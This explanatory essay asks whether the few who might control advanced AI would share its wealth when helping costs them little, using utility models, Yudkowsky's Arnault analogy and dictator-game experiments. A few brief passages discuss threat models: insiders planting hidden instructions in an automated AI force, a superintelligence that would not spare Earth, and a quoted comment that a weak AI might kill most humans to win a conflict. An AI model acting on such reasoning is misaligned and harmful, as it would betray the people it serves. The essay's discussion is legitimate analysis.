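# Will the controllers of advanced AI help others when helping costs almost nothing?

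## The argument that cheap help makes concentrated control safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies aim to build systems that can do almost any work a person can do, and some researchers expect such systems to make the world many times richer. The controllers of advanced AI are the person or small group whose instructions the most capable systems carry out, such as the heads of an AI company or of a state. Control is concentrated when a few controllers can decide how to use AI's output and nobody else can overrule them.

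Concentrated control of advanced AI alarms many people because it would leave most of humanity dependent on the goodwill of a few. Others worry less. They argue that if AI makes its controllers rich enough, the controllers could give every person on Earth a comfortable life and hardly notice the expense, so they probably would. They usually assume that AI systems will obey their controllers. Whether anyone can keep very capable AI under control is a separate question.

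### What advanced AI could do to wealth and to power

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider what would follow from superintelligence, a general AI that far exceeds human cognitive abilities. They picture cheap machines that replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and an economy that grows far faster than any before it. They do not argue that this will happen, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for something close to it. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, research as a whole speeds up sharply, and a century of technological progress could take less than ten years.

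Robots would then extend the speed-up to factories. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. It can work almost around the clock, about five times the worker's hours, so its labour is worth $250,000 a year, while running it costs perhaps $25,000. It pays for itself in under six months, and owners who put all the earnings into more robots could double their stock about twice a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a century's technological progress alone would more than double average incomes, and that robot labour would raise them much further. It adds that nothing guarantees people will share the gains.

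The same changes could move power into fewer hands. Wages are spread more evenly than income from capital, so if machines replace workers, income shifts towards those who own the machines. An early lead may also widen. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy case in which the growth rate keeps rising, with output at time *t* equal to *e* raised to the power *t*². If two economies follow this path and one is a unit of time ahead, it is about 20 times as large as its rival when the rival reaches *t* = 1, and about 150 times as large at *t* = 2.

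Force matters as much as money. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with an army and a civil service of AI systems built to obey would no longer need them. The most likely controllers are therefore the heads of the leading AI companies, heads of state who already command an army, and military officials or company insiders able to plant hidden instructions in an automated force.

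The market is already somewhat concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 industry estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through paid APIs. This is far from concentrated control, since customers can switch suppliers and governments can still regulate all three companies. Bostrom and his co-authors claim only that extreme concentration is more likely in a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times.

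### The seven premises

The hopeful argument starts from the wealth and ends with the safety of people who have no power. Its supporters seldom write out every step. In full it needs seven premises:

1. AI will make a good life for everyone cost its controllers a tiny share of what they hold.
2. Nearly everyone cares at least a little about strangers.
3. When help is cheap enough, slight care suffices to produce it.
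4. Controllers will notice who needs help.
5. Their care will take in everyone.
6. Controllers will be like most people in these respects.
7. The help will last.

Conclusion: concentrated control would still leave everyone well off.

Bostrom and colleagues offer a calculation for premise 1. They imagine an economy in which 5% of world output would pay every human being $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare. For 7.6 billion people, the payments total about $300 trillion, so world output would have to reach roughly $6,000 trillion, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on how one compares prices across countries. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace the necessary six or so doublings would take about two hundred years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects doublings every year or even every month once machines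 match human minds, which would shorten this to six years or six months. Each further doubling would halve the share of output needed, provided that the cost of what people consider a good life did not rise with the economy.

They also use an example to show how premise 3 is supposed to work. A planner cares mostly about people who like cheap meat and a little about animals. While the country is poor, the planner allows factory farming. As the country grows richer, the extra cost of better treatment matters less, until even the planner's slight concern for animals outweighs it and the planner changes the law. A planner with no concern for animals would never do so. On this view, the people in charge of a very rich world need to care "at least a tiny little bit", but the difference between caring a little and caring a lot matters less as wealth grows.

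Premises 4 to 7 get less attention, but the conclusion fails without them. A controller who cares slightly about others will not help a person whose need he never learns of. He may care about compatriots but not foreigners. Studies of ordinary people are a poor guide to how controllers will behave if those who seize power are unlike ordinary people. And a controller whom nobody can overrule can stop helping at any time.

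Even if each of the argument's seven premises is likely, the conclusion may not be. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. They are probably not independent, since a controller who cares more will also look harder for people in need, and this raises the chance that all of them hold. The conclusion could also be true even if some premises are false, for instance if laws compelled controllers to share.

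### Who holds the hope and who rejects it

Several people who might control advanced AI publicly promise abundance. After a White House meeting on AI in September 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, said the most likely outcome was an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" (Kanchwala 2026, *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*). The investor Vinod Khosla had already said that Musk's earlier forecast, that money would stop mattering, would come true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

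Other company heads do not rely on generosity. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours public wealth funds that would give citizens an ownership stake in what AI earns. Both plans need a government strong enough to collect the tax or protect the stake, but under concentrated control nobody outside the controlling group is that strong.

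The most developed case that great wealth weakens greed is the engineer Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). Drexler assumes that the value of resources to their owner rises with their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. If two parties each own half of everything and the total grows by 50%, a party that grabs 90% of it ends with 2.7 times its old holding, compared with 1.5 times under an equal split, and the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, an equal split multiplies each holding by 1,000, worth 3 points on a logarithmic scale. Grabbing 90% multiplies it by 1,800, worth about 3.26 points, and even the loser is 200 times richer than before. Grabbing therefore adds little value, and it risks a fight in which the grabber could lose everything.

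Drexler's argument applies better to rivals who can hurt each other than to a lone controller. If nobody can resist, the controller does not risk a fight, and the argument's only remaining reason to share is that the controller would gain little by keeping the last few per cent. Drexler admits other gaps in a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The argument works for a single decision, made in advance, about the whole expansion, but somebody who grows rich in stages may want each new doubling as much as the last. More wealth for everyone also does not satisfy people who value power over others.

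Bostrom and colleagues often come close to this hope without quite sharing it. They use "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity) for a future in which the powerful spend a minute fraction of their resources on things like a basic income for all. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give the whole world an excellent quality of life, it would matter most that the state gave more than 0%. But they present this future as something to secure and don't predict it. They mention two ways to secure it: letting many actors with different values each keep some influence, or making sure that at least one extremely powerful actor is generous. Concentrated control largely rules out the first.

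The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that a tiny amount of redistribution plus private charity might let the poor "live like kings". But he finds it fairly likely that governments will step in and that voters will tax the very rich once growth no longer depends on them. This would require democracy to survive, but it wouldn't require the controllers of AI to be kind.

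The purest form of the argument appears in online forums, in comments replying to gloomier essays about AI. The commenters reason that the cost of looking after people falls as wealth grows, so a few mildly caring people among the powerful could be enough. One estimates that the necessary gift is perhaps a millionth of a fortune and thinks only a very callous person would withhold it. Another asks what anybody would do with tens of thousands of stars that they could not do with two or three. A third compares the kind controller to today's vegans, who give something up for animals that can do nothing for them in return. That comparison also counts against the argument, because factory farming has continued even though some people are vegan.

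Those who reject this hope point to how people spend money now. One forum critic observes that the typical American gives nothing to relieve poverty abroad, and likens the hope to that of a peasant in 1023 who expects the French of 2023 to be so rich that nobody outside France dies of a preventable disease. On this view, the rich never run out of uses for resources because they can always spend more on lengthening their own lives. In *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, Matthew Barnett defines alignment as getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Most of what people buy serves their own desires, so he expects aligned AI to serve mainly the consumption of the people alive at the time. He has also pointed out that billionaires give away only a small part of their fortunes.

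Barnett disagrees with the hopeful side less than he seems to. He doubts that wealth will make people altruistic, but he also expects markets and regulation to shape what AI systems do more than a handful of developers will, and he thinks people could fare well if property rights and the rule of law hold. Alexander summarises a different objection, that modern states share wealth partly because a strong economy needs educated and fairly free citizens, and cheap AI labour takes away much of that reason. If the objection is right, some of the sharing that now looks like goodwill is self-interest, and it would stop once states no longer benefited from it.

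### The dictator game and the free gain

Much of this dispute is about what people do for strangers who can neither reward nor punish them. Economists study this with simple experiments such as the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide money with a stranger. An experimenter might give Anna $10 and tell her that she may pass any part of it to a person in another room, whom she will never meet. If she passes $2, she keeps $8. Because the stranger cannot bargain or retaliate, anything Anna gives has to come from a motive other than fear of him, such as kindness, a sense of fairness or a wish to look decent to the experimenter.

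A free gain is a benefit that one person can give another without losing anything. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose Anna must choose between two payments. One gives her $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gives her $6 and the stranger $5. Choosing the second costs her nothing, so even slight goodwill should lead her to choose it. If she chooses the first, she must either be indifferent or want the stranger to have less.

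A controller's choice would lie between these two cases, much nearer to the free gain. Passing $2 costs Anna a fifth of her money, whereas the sums Bostrom and colleagues imagine are 5% or 0.1% of a very large total. Anna also decides once, about a few dollars and one other person, while a controller would keep deciding for billions of people for as long as the control lasted.

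## What it means for help to cost almost nothing

In Premise 1 of the hopeful argument, cost means a share of the controllers' wealth. But people also call a gift cheap when the amount is small, or when the giver hardly misses it, and a gift can be cheap in one sense and expensive in another. Bostrom and colleagues propose an income for everyone that would take a small share of the economy they imagine, yet total more than twice what the world produced in 2017. Ten dollars is a small amount, but it is half the wealth of someone who has twenty.

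A giver sacrifices whatever he wanted and must now go without. A slightly kind person will help if the sacrifice is slight, but giving away a small share of one's wealth can still be a large sacrifice. Suppose two people have $100 million each and could each give away $100,000, or 0.1% of their fortune. One wants a comfortable house, good doctors and time with her family. She has already paid for all of it and would never miss the money. The other collects paintings and wants each new one as much as he wanted the last, so giving would mean going without a painting he wants as much as he wanted his first. If he would not give up a painting to help strangers when he owned ten, he won't do it now that he owns a thousand.

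### Three kinds of preference

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every way of spending money, and they assume the person picks the one with the highest number. Suppose a controller has *B* dollars, of which he spends *x* on himself and *g* on helping others. Let *k* be the value he puts on a dollar of help compared with a dollar for himself. If he cares only slightly about others, *k* is far below 1.

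Satiable preferences are wants that can be fully met, after which more resources add nothing. The research group Forethought uses a formula of this kind in *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026):

*u* = min(*x*, *T*) + *kg*

Here min(*x*, *T*) means the smaller of *x* and *T*, and *T* is the amount that meets all his private wants. Until he has spent *T* on himself, another dollar for himself adds 1 and a dollar of help adds only *k*, so he spends on himself. Beyond that point, a dollar for himself adds nothing and a dollar of help still adds *k*, so he gives away all the rest. The hopeful argument therefore holds for him as long as *k* is above zero.

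Linear preferences are wants for which each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, however much one has:

*u* = *x* + *kg*

He gives nothing if *k* is below 1 and everything if it is above 1. The size of his fortune doesn't affect this choice, so economic growth cannot make him generous.

Fixed-share giving means giving the same fraction of one's resources whatever one's wealth and however cheap the help:

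*u* = (1 − *s*) ln *x* + *s* ln *g*

The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as its argument grows. An extra dollar for himself adds (1 − *s*)/*x*, and an extra dollar of help adds *s*/*g*. He shifts money between the two until these gains are equal, which happens when *g* = *sB*. If *s* is 1%, he gives 1% of his holdings.

Suppose a single controller holds $100 trillion in a world of 10 billion other people. If he is satiable, assume he wants $1 trillion for himself, a deliberately high figure. If he is linear, assume he values a dollar of help to others as much as 99 cents for himself.

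| Controller's preferences | He spends on himself | Each other person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable, with wants that $1 trillion can meet | $1 trillion | $9,900 |
| Fixed share of 1% | $99 trillion | $100 |
| Linear, with help valued at 99% of private spending | $100 trillion | nothing |

If the fortune grows a thousandfold, the satiable controller gives each person nearly $10 million and the fixed-share giver gives $100,000. The linear controller still gives nothing, although he values a dollar for someone else at 99 cents, almost as much as a dollar for himself. If he valued it at $1.01, he would give away everything.

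The hopeful argument therefore still holds if the rich give a fixed share, but only once their fortunes are large enough. To pay 10 billion people $40,000 a year, someone who gives 1% would need an income of $40,000 trillion a year, more than six times the output that Bostrom and colleagues imagine. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) relies on a larger share, Dario Amodei's pledge to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander jokes that even if a few oligarchs capture the gains from AI, the worst that can happen to anyone else is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. This depends on someone like Amodei gaining control and then keeping his word.

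Forethought thinks most people today give a fixed share of their money, because donors rarely raise the percentage they give after learning that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. Experiments that vary the price of giving test this more directly. Forethought's suggested explanation models a person as a selfish half and a moral half that bargain over a single budget. If extra money loses value for both halves in the same way, they settle on a constant split. If it loses value only for the selfish half, the moral half's share grows with wealth. So someone who has always given 2% might give a larger share as a trillionaire, and his past giving cannot show which case applies to him.

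### A single controller in Forethought's model

Real people want several things at once, and some of their wants fade faster than others. Forethought's main example has three kinds of spending:

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

In this formula, *x* is spending on basic goods such as food, shelter and personal luxuries, and each dollar adds less value than the one before. *y* is spending on private projects, and each dollar adds the same value. Forethought's examples include simulations of oneself and societies that live by one's own culture. *g* is spending on things that everybody values, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Forethought also counts poverty relief among the goods that many people want for moral reasons, and here *g* can stand for help to others. Every unit of every good costs $1, and one decision-maker again holds $100 trillion.

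He starts with basic goods. At a spending level of *x*, another dollar on them adds 1/(2√*x*). That is 0.5 after he has spent $1, 0.05 after $100, and 0.025 after $400. A dollar on private projects always adds 0.025, so after spending $400 on basics he puts every further dollar into his projects. He spends nothing on help, because a dollar of it adds 0.000000000005, a five-billionth of what a dollar of private projects adds. His final budget is $400 for basics and the rest of his $100 trillion for private projects. If he were a million times richer, he would still spend $400 on basics and nothing on help.

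Forethought chose the numbers for illustration, and $400 is too little to live on in luxury. But a lone controller's choice doesn't depend on the factor being five billion, because he would give nothing even if he valued private projects only 1% more than help. Forethought thinks people may well value them thousands or millions of times more, and that billions is somewhat plausible. The size of the factor matters when many people decide together, and the model then gives a different result.

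Even without the private projects in the formula, the controller may give nothing. Suppose he wants only basic goods and a little help for others. He would start helping once another dollar of basics added less than 5 × 10⁻¹². With a square root, that happens only after he has spent 10²² dollars on himself, 100 million times his fortune, so he gives nothing. With a logarithm, it happens at $200 billion, which leaves $9,980 for each of the others. He cares less and less about extra luxuries under both formulas, but he helps only under the logarithm. The hopeful argument therefore needs private wants to fade quickly.

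A controller's concern for others might also fade as he gives more. He could care a great deal about saving strangers from hunger and not at all about buying them a second home. Suppose he values his own projects linearly and counts another dollar of help as worth *c*/*g* dollars to himself, where *g* is what he has already given. He gives until *g* = *c*. If *c* is $1 trillion, everyone gets $100, whether he holds $100 trillion or a thousand times more. The amount he gives depends on how strongly he feels about other people's basic needs, not on his wealth. Forethought considers a combination of linear private wants and fading moral ones less plausible than the reverse, but many people do seem to feel more strongly about hunger than about other people's comfort. His help could cover everyone's needs, but slight concern would not be enough, because he must value the last dollar of help needed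 as much as a dollar for himself.

### Why wants might never run out

Most people do not seem to want unlimited wealth. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. This is some evidence that the controllers of advanced AI could be satisfied with limited wealth, but between 8% and 39% of people in each country wanted as much money as they could get, and those people placed more value on power and success. The answers also reflect what money can buy now. People who chose $10 million might want more if money could buy a longer life or a planet.

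A single unlimited want would be enough to undermine the hopeful argument. Forethought points out that very rich people would soon satisfy the wants that fade as they are met. They would then spend nearly all their money on any linear wants they had, meaning wants that stay just as strong however much they get. Someone could have modest tastes in houses, food and clothes and still have one project that would use up a galaxy's resources.

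Rank is an obvious candidate for something that stays scarce as people get richer. John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that within a century people in the richer countries would live four to eight times better, and that the struggle for subsistence would be nearly over. He made an exception for goods that people want in order to rise above others. The desire for these "may indeed be insatiable", because it grows as the general standard of living rises. Economists call them positional goods. An address in the most exclusive street is one, since growth can't let everyone live there.

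A gift that costs a controller little money can still be a large sacrifice if he cares about being richer than others. Suppose he has $100,000 trillion, 10 billion other people have $1,000 each, and he cares about how many times richer he is than they are. Doubling everyone else's wealth would cost him $10 trillion, or 0.01% of what he has, but it would halve that ratio. He may instead compare himself only with other controllers, in which case helping the poor would not lower his rank and might win him admiration. Keynes hoped that, once getting rich no longer served a social purpose, people would come to see the love of money as a kind of sickness. He still expected many to go on chasing wealth unless they found a substitute.

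Longer life is another want that money might never satisfy. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) offers an explanation for why Americans spend a growing share of their income on health. Somebody who already owns two cars and several televisions gains little from another, but an extra year of life gives him another year to enjoy everything he owns. In the paper's model, the health share keeps growing as long as income does, and reaches 33% by the middle of this century. But one person can use only so much healthcare, so the want would be limitless only if more resources kept buying more time. People who expect humans to live one day as computer programs think this would happen, because each star holds a finite stock of energy and a longer life uses more of it.

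Projects in space could also absorb any amount of money. In January 2026 the board of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, granted him 1 billion shares. To receive them all, he must bring the company to a market value of $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent Mars colony of at least 1 million people, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). The award adds to his existing stake, Fortune (2026) notes, and he holds 85.1% of the votes. The colony would compete with help for people on Earth, though it is hardly a selfish luxury and its million inhabitants might live well. When it was finished, there would be other planets to settle. People with no interest in yachts may still want to spread an ideology, a nation or a religion as far as possible.

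The usual reply is that nobody can say what they would do with thousands of stars. One forum commenter argues that the difference between owning a planet and owning half of one is much smaller than the difference between a good house and a cheap flat. This seems right for a person with one body and one lifetime, and the study by Bain and Bongiorno supports it. It is much less convincing for the wants just described, because a person who wants to live as long as the energy lasts, or to fill the stars with people who share his faith, has a use for ten thousand of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, adds that we cannot infer much from the modest wants of people who have never been offered the universe.

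Some unlimited wants are moral, and these could make a controller more likely to help others. Forethought cites two theoretical reasons for valuing good linearly, neither of which applies to private luxuries. First, on some standard assumptions about population ethics, if the value of doing good here does not depend on what exists in distant galaxies, then each additional happy life counts equally. Second, if the universe contains far more good than any person can affect, then even diminishing returns are almost linear over the small range he can influence. A controller persuaded by these reasons might keep little for himself and spend the rest on others. However, he might not spend it on people now alive if he thought the same money could create more happiness by founding new societies elsewhere.

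### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject is about AI systems, not human controllers. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development had claimed that superintelligent systems would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to use. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he imagines systems that surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would lose them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy. He compares this to the French luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault would not send you $77 just because you asked.

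Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky observes that his desire for the cookie, rather than his $170 billion, would explain almost all of the purchase. There are also far more ways to spend $77 than Arnault could afford. If he chose among them at random, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, so a low price isn't enough to get a cause funded.

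Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful mind will not give up even a sliver of its wealth for a goal in which it has no interest, and he does not deny that Arnault does good. His claim applies equally to people, since a controller who felt nothing for strangers would not help them, however little it cost. But according to premise 2, nearly everyone feels something for strangers. Whether such a person helps depends on whether his slight concern outweighs what else he could do with the money, and the comparison with Arnault doesn't settle that. Humanity also includes a human controller's family and everyone he has ever met, whereas to an indifferent machine it might be one item among billions.

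Readers of the essay objected that Arnault was a bad example. One pointed out that he has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so a prediction that such a rich man would give something to the less fortunate would have been right. Another put the total at around $100 million, which is roughly 0.1% of his wealth and about a cent for each person on Earth. A controller who gave away the same fraction of $100 trillion would provide $10 per person. The fact that a rich man gives something is therefore weak evidence that he would give enough, although giving at the same rate from a fortune thousands of times larger would begin to change lives.

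Another reader noted that Arnault cannot give $77 to everyone who asks, since giving that much to everyone on Earth would cost more than three times what he owns. He refuses partly because he could not do the same for everyone, but a controller with enough wealth could. This is a fair objection to using billionaires' present behaviour to predict what such a controller would do. The same reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction, and many people would agree.

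It also matters whether people are asking for a gift or to keep what they have. Arnault may refuse a stranger's request for money and still be reluctant to take the stranger's house. Most people would start with homes and some land and savings, and a controller of ordinary decency might let them keep these. That would protect people who own enough to live on, but those who lived on wages that AI has taken away would still need somebody to give them an income.

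Another comment on the essay suggests that an AI system might care about you a little, but not enough to keep you alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar for your survival when the food, air and space you need are worth far more to it. Human controllers could face a milder version of this. If AI makes land and energy much more productive, farmland that feeds a village could also hold a data centre or a power plant, and keeping the village would cost the controller whatever those would have earned. Growth lowers the price of many things people need, but it might raise the price of the land they live on.

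### Costs that remain when money is no object

Helping takes a controller's attention as well as money. If he spent one second thinking about each of 10 billion people, he would need more than 300 years. He would have to leave the work to AI systems, and perhaps he could order them to make sure that nobody went without. He would still have to decide what the order covered, what to do when people wanted incompatible things, and whether to check the results. None of this takes long for one person with obedient machines, but he has no more hours in the day than anyone else, and wealth does not make the task less dull.

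Helping people carries risks that a controller of advanced AI can't easily delegate. They may use what he gives them to fight each other, or he may worry that they will use it against him. Food and medicine wouldn't make them much stronger, but land, computing power, their own AI systems and the freedom to organise would. These would also let people build good lives for themselves. A nervous controller could therefore keep people comfortable but withhold what they need to be independent.

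Greater wealth makes the money spent on helping a smaller share of the controller's fortune, but it does not shrink the risk that helping will make him lose everything. Suppose an income for everyone costs $1 trillion and raises the chance of that loss by one percentage point. If he holds $100 trillion, the money is 1% of his fortune, and the expected loss from the added risk is also 1%. If he becomes a thousand times richer, the money falls to 0.001% of his fortune, but the expected loss is still 1%, now $1,000 trillion. The risk also matters to a satiable controller who has all he wants, because he could lose it, perhaps along with his life.

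Helping may pose little danger to a controller who is far enough ahead. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay in the same debate about AI systems, guesses that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. A human controller with a loyal automated army might be almost as secure against the public, though not against rivals in his own circle. The same commenter thinks that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI system to win a conflict. If human controllers are also least secure at first, helping would seem most dangerous to them when many people were losing their wages. Refusing would be dangerous too, since hungry people rebel, and fear might make an insecure ruler generous. A ruler with nothing to fear from anyone could help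 safely, but kindness would be his only remaining reason to do so.

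## Do people help when it is free?

If nearly everyone cares a little about strangers, and a little care is enough when helping costs almost nothing (premises 2 and 3), people who can help a stranger at no cost should almost always do it. Economists have tested this by giving people the chance to benefit a stranger for free.

### Free gains that people refuse

The economists Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students. In five of the games, the chooser's decision affected only the other person's payment. In four of these, the other person moved first and could have taken a different outcome instead of letting the chooser decide. Payments were in points, and 100 points were worth $1 in Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

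| What the other person did first | Chooser gets | Other person gets | Choosers who refused the free gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 400 or 750 | 31% |
| Gave up a sure 750 that would have left the chooser with nothing | 400 | 400 or 750 | 6% |
| Turned down 550 for each of them | 400 | 400 or 750 | 33% |
| Turned down an outcome that paid the chooser 1,000 | 125 | 75 or 125 | 34% |
| Turned down an outcome that paid the chooser 900 | 400 | 200 or 400 | 35% |

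The first row is the cleanest test because the other person had done nothing to please or annoy the chooser. Eight of 26 people refused to let a stranger have an extra $3.50. Hardly anyone refused after the other person had done them a favour, though the two groups were in different cities. In the last two rows, a third of choosers refused even though the other person could at most end up with as much as they had. Some were probably punishing the other person for having just cost them money.

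People dislike being overtaken more than they dislike being equalled. Charness and Rabin also report an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf in which the chooser always received 600 pesetas. About 33% refused to raise the other person's payment from 600 to 900, but only 11% refused to raise it from 400 to 600. In another version, 108 choosers could set the other person's payment anywhere from 300 to 1,200, and 74% chose the maximum while 8% chose less than they received. A controller of advanced AI would stay far ahead of everyone he helped, so the 11% refusal rate is a better guide to his behaviour than the 33%.

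Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Pareto Damaging Behaviors*, gave people many more chances to leave a free gain unused. Each of 58 subjects made 50 choices on a computer screen, each time from a new set of possible payments with a step-shaped boundary. Three tokens were worth a dollar. In one such set, for example, a subject could keep up to 80 tokens if the other person got no more than 30, or up to 40 if the other person got no more than 90. A subject who kept 80 and passed only 10 would waste 20 tokens that the other person could have had at no cost to the subject.

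Fisman and colleagues excluded five subjects who often made choices that left both people worse off than necessary, along with 14 similar choices by others. Of the remaining 2,636 choices, 762 (29%) wasted a free gain. Only the other person lost in 513 of these, only the chooser in 213, and both in 36, so the other person lost in about a fifth of all the choices. Envy explains little of this, since 83% of the choices that hurt only the other person made the two payments less equal.

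### Indifference, rivalry or lack of effort

A person might pass up a free chance to help a stranger because he does not care, because he wants the stranger to have less, or because he does not bother to look for the better option. Fisman and colleagues could partly separate these motives because they had 50 choices from each subject. Of the 53 subjects they analysed, 26 kept as much as they could and then gave the other person as much as that allowed. Another seven always chose one of the two corners of the step and sometimes gave up tokens to benefit the other person. These 33 people (62%) reliably helped when it was free.

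Seven subjects kept the maximum and passed amounts that followed no pattern. They look indifferent, because they passed no less when they stood to be further ahead. Three kept the maximum and passed nothing, which fits rivalry. The other ten acted on several motives, and nine of them often gave up their own tokens just to reduce the gap.

Laziness could account for some of the rest. The pointer started every round at zero for both people. A subject who moved it straight up as far as it would go got the most for himself and left the other person with nothing. This takes less effort than moving it up and then across, so the three apparent rivals may have just taken the shortest route. Fisman and colleagues could have tested this by varying the starting point, but they did not. A lazy controller would be easier to deal with than a spiteful one, since he could tell his AI systems to do the work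 of helping for him.

The generosity game removes the chooser's own payment from the decision altogether. Güth, Levati and Ploner (2009), in *Making the World a Better Place*, gave each chooser a fixed €6 and let him decide how much a stranger would get. The results depended on the range he could choose from:

- When the stranger could get €1 to €5, 21 of 32 choosers gave the maximum and none gave the minimum.
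- When the stranger could get €7 to €11, 15 of 32 gave the maximum and 8 gave the minimum.
- When the range ran from €1 to €11, 15 of 32 gave the maximum, 10 gave exactly €6 and 2 gave the minimum.

Few people tried to keep the stranger as poor as possible, but many gave less than they could. In the first case, a third of choosers gave less than the full €5, even though giving it all would still have left them with more than the stranger. Another group played the same game, except that the stranger could veto the result and leave both with nothing. In that group, 31 of 32 choosers gave the maximum. Evidently, some people who withhold a free gain from a powerless stranger will give it if he can hurt them, but under concentrated control nobody could hurt the controller.

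A preference for equality can also limit how much people give when giving is free. In *Equity versus Efficiency*, Güth, Pull and colleagues (2010) ran a classroom version with three players. They fixed the payments of two players and let one of them choose what the third received. When both fixed payments were 6, the chooser could give the third player anything from nothing to 10. Most chose 6, which gave all three the same amount, and almost nobody gave 10. When the fixed payments differed and full equality was impossible, many more choosers gave the maximum. A controller of advanced AI who preferred equality would have reason to give more, since everyone else would start far below him.

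### When help has a price

Helping billions of people would cost a controller something, so the hopeful argument depends on people still being kind when it costs them a little. Economists measure this cost by the price of giving, the amount the giver loses for each unit the recipient gains. In the experiment by Charness and Grosskopf, 67% of choosers gave up 25 pesetas, about 18 cents, to raise the other person's payment from 625 to 1,200 pesetas. The price was about 4 cents per dollar of help, and about as many people paid it as chose to help in the comparable game where helping was free.

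Fisman and colleagues' subjects were much less willing to pay. The 26 who kept the maximum and gave away whatever was left over accepted free gains for the other person, but would not give up tokens for him even when each token lost would have given him between 3 and 14. When helping was cheapest, at a price below about 0.25, subjects chose the option that was best for the other person only a fifth of the time. The gap may be due to two differences. Charness and Grosskopf offered only two options, which forced people to be either generous or not, and the amounts to be given up were tiny. In the step experiment, a subject could lose several dollars even at a low price.

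Tie-breaking kindness would be enough in a controller with satiable preferences, but useless in one who always has something else he wants.

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving more systematically. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens with an anonymous partner, and changed what a token was worth to each of them. The students passed about 23% of their tokens when a token was worth the same to both, and about 31% when it was worth twice as much to the partner. A group of 34 students also faced more extreme prices. They passed 8.5% when a token was worth four times as much to themselves, and 37% when it was worth four times as much to the partner. The students therefore gave a larger share when giving cost less, whereas people who give a fixed share would have passed the same fraction each time.

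The average combines students who behaved quite differently. Forty (23%) kept everything at every price. Twenty-five always made the two payments equal, so they gave up less when helping was cheaper. For example, with 40 tokens worth 1 point each to them and 4 points each to the partner, passing 8 tokens gives both people 32 points. Eleven gave all the tokens to whoever could get more points from them, as someone with linear preferences would if he valued a stranger's money as much as his own. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Kariv and Markovits, 2005), a companion experiment, found a similar spread, from people who maximised the total payment to people who cared only for themselves.

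Andreoni and Miller fitted a formula to another 43 students, whose choices were close to selfish. If *p* is the price of giving, it predicts that such a student gives away the share

*p*^(−1.636) / (20.18 + *p*^(−1.636))

of what he has. At a price of 1 this is about 5%, and at a price of 0.25 it is about 32%. At a price of 0.01, far below anything the students faced, it would be 99%. This is the most encouraging number in the experimental record for the hopeful argument, because it describes fairly selfish people. It is also an extrapolation, and the 40 students who never gave would still give nothing.

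The formula does not include the giver's wealth, so at a price of 1 a student who became a million times richer would still give 5%. Wealth does not lower a controller's price of giving either, since he still cannot spend on himself any dollar he gives away. The price would fall only if the things other people need became cheaper relative to the things he wants.

### Larger sums and better charities

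Experiments that vary the sum of money come closer to testing how wealth affects generosity. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined such studies, with 3,233 participants in all. It cites an earlier review of the dictator game in which people gave about 28% on average and 36% gave nothing. With larger stakes, people gave a slightly smaller share. The difference was about 0.14 standard deviations, but it grew with the gap between the low and high stakes. The paper's regression predicts a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations when one sum is a hundred times the other.

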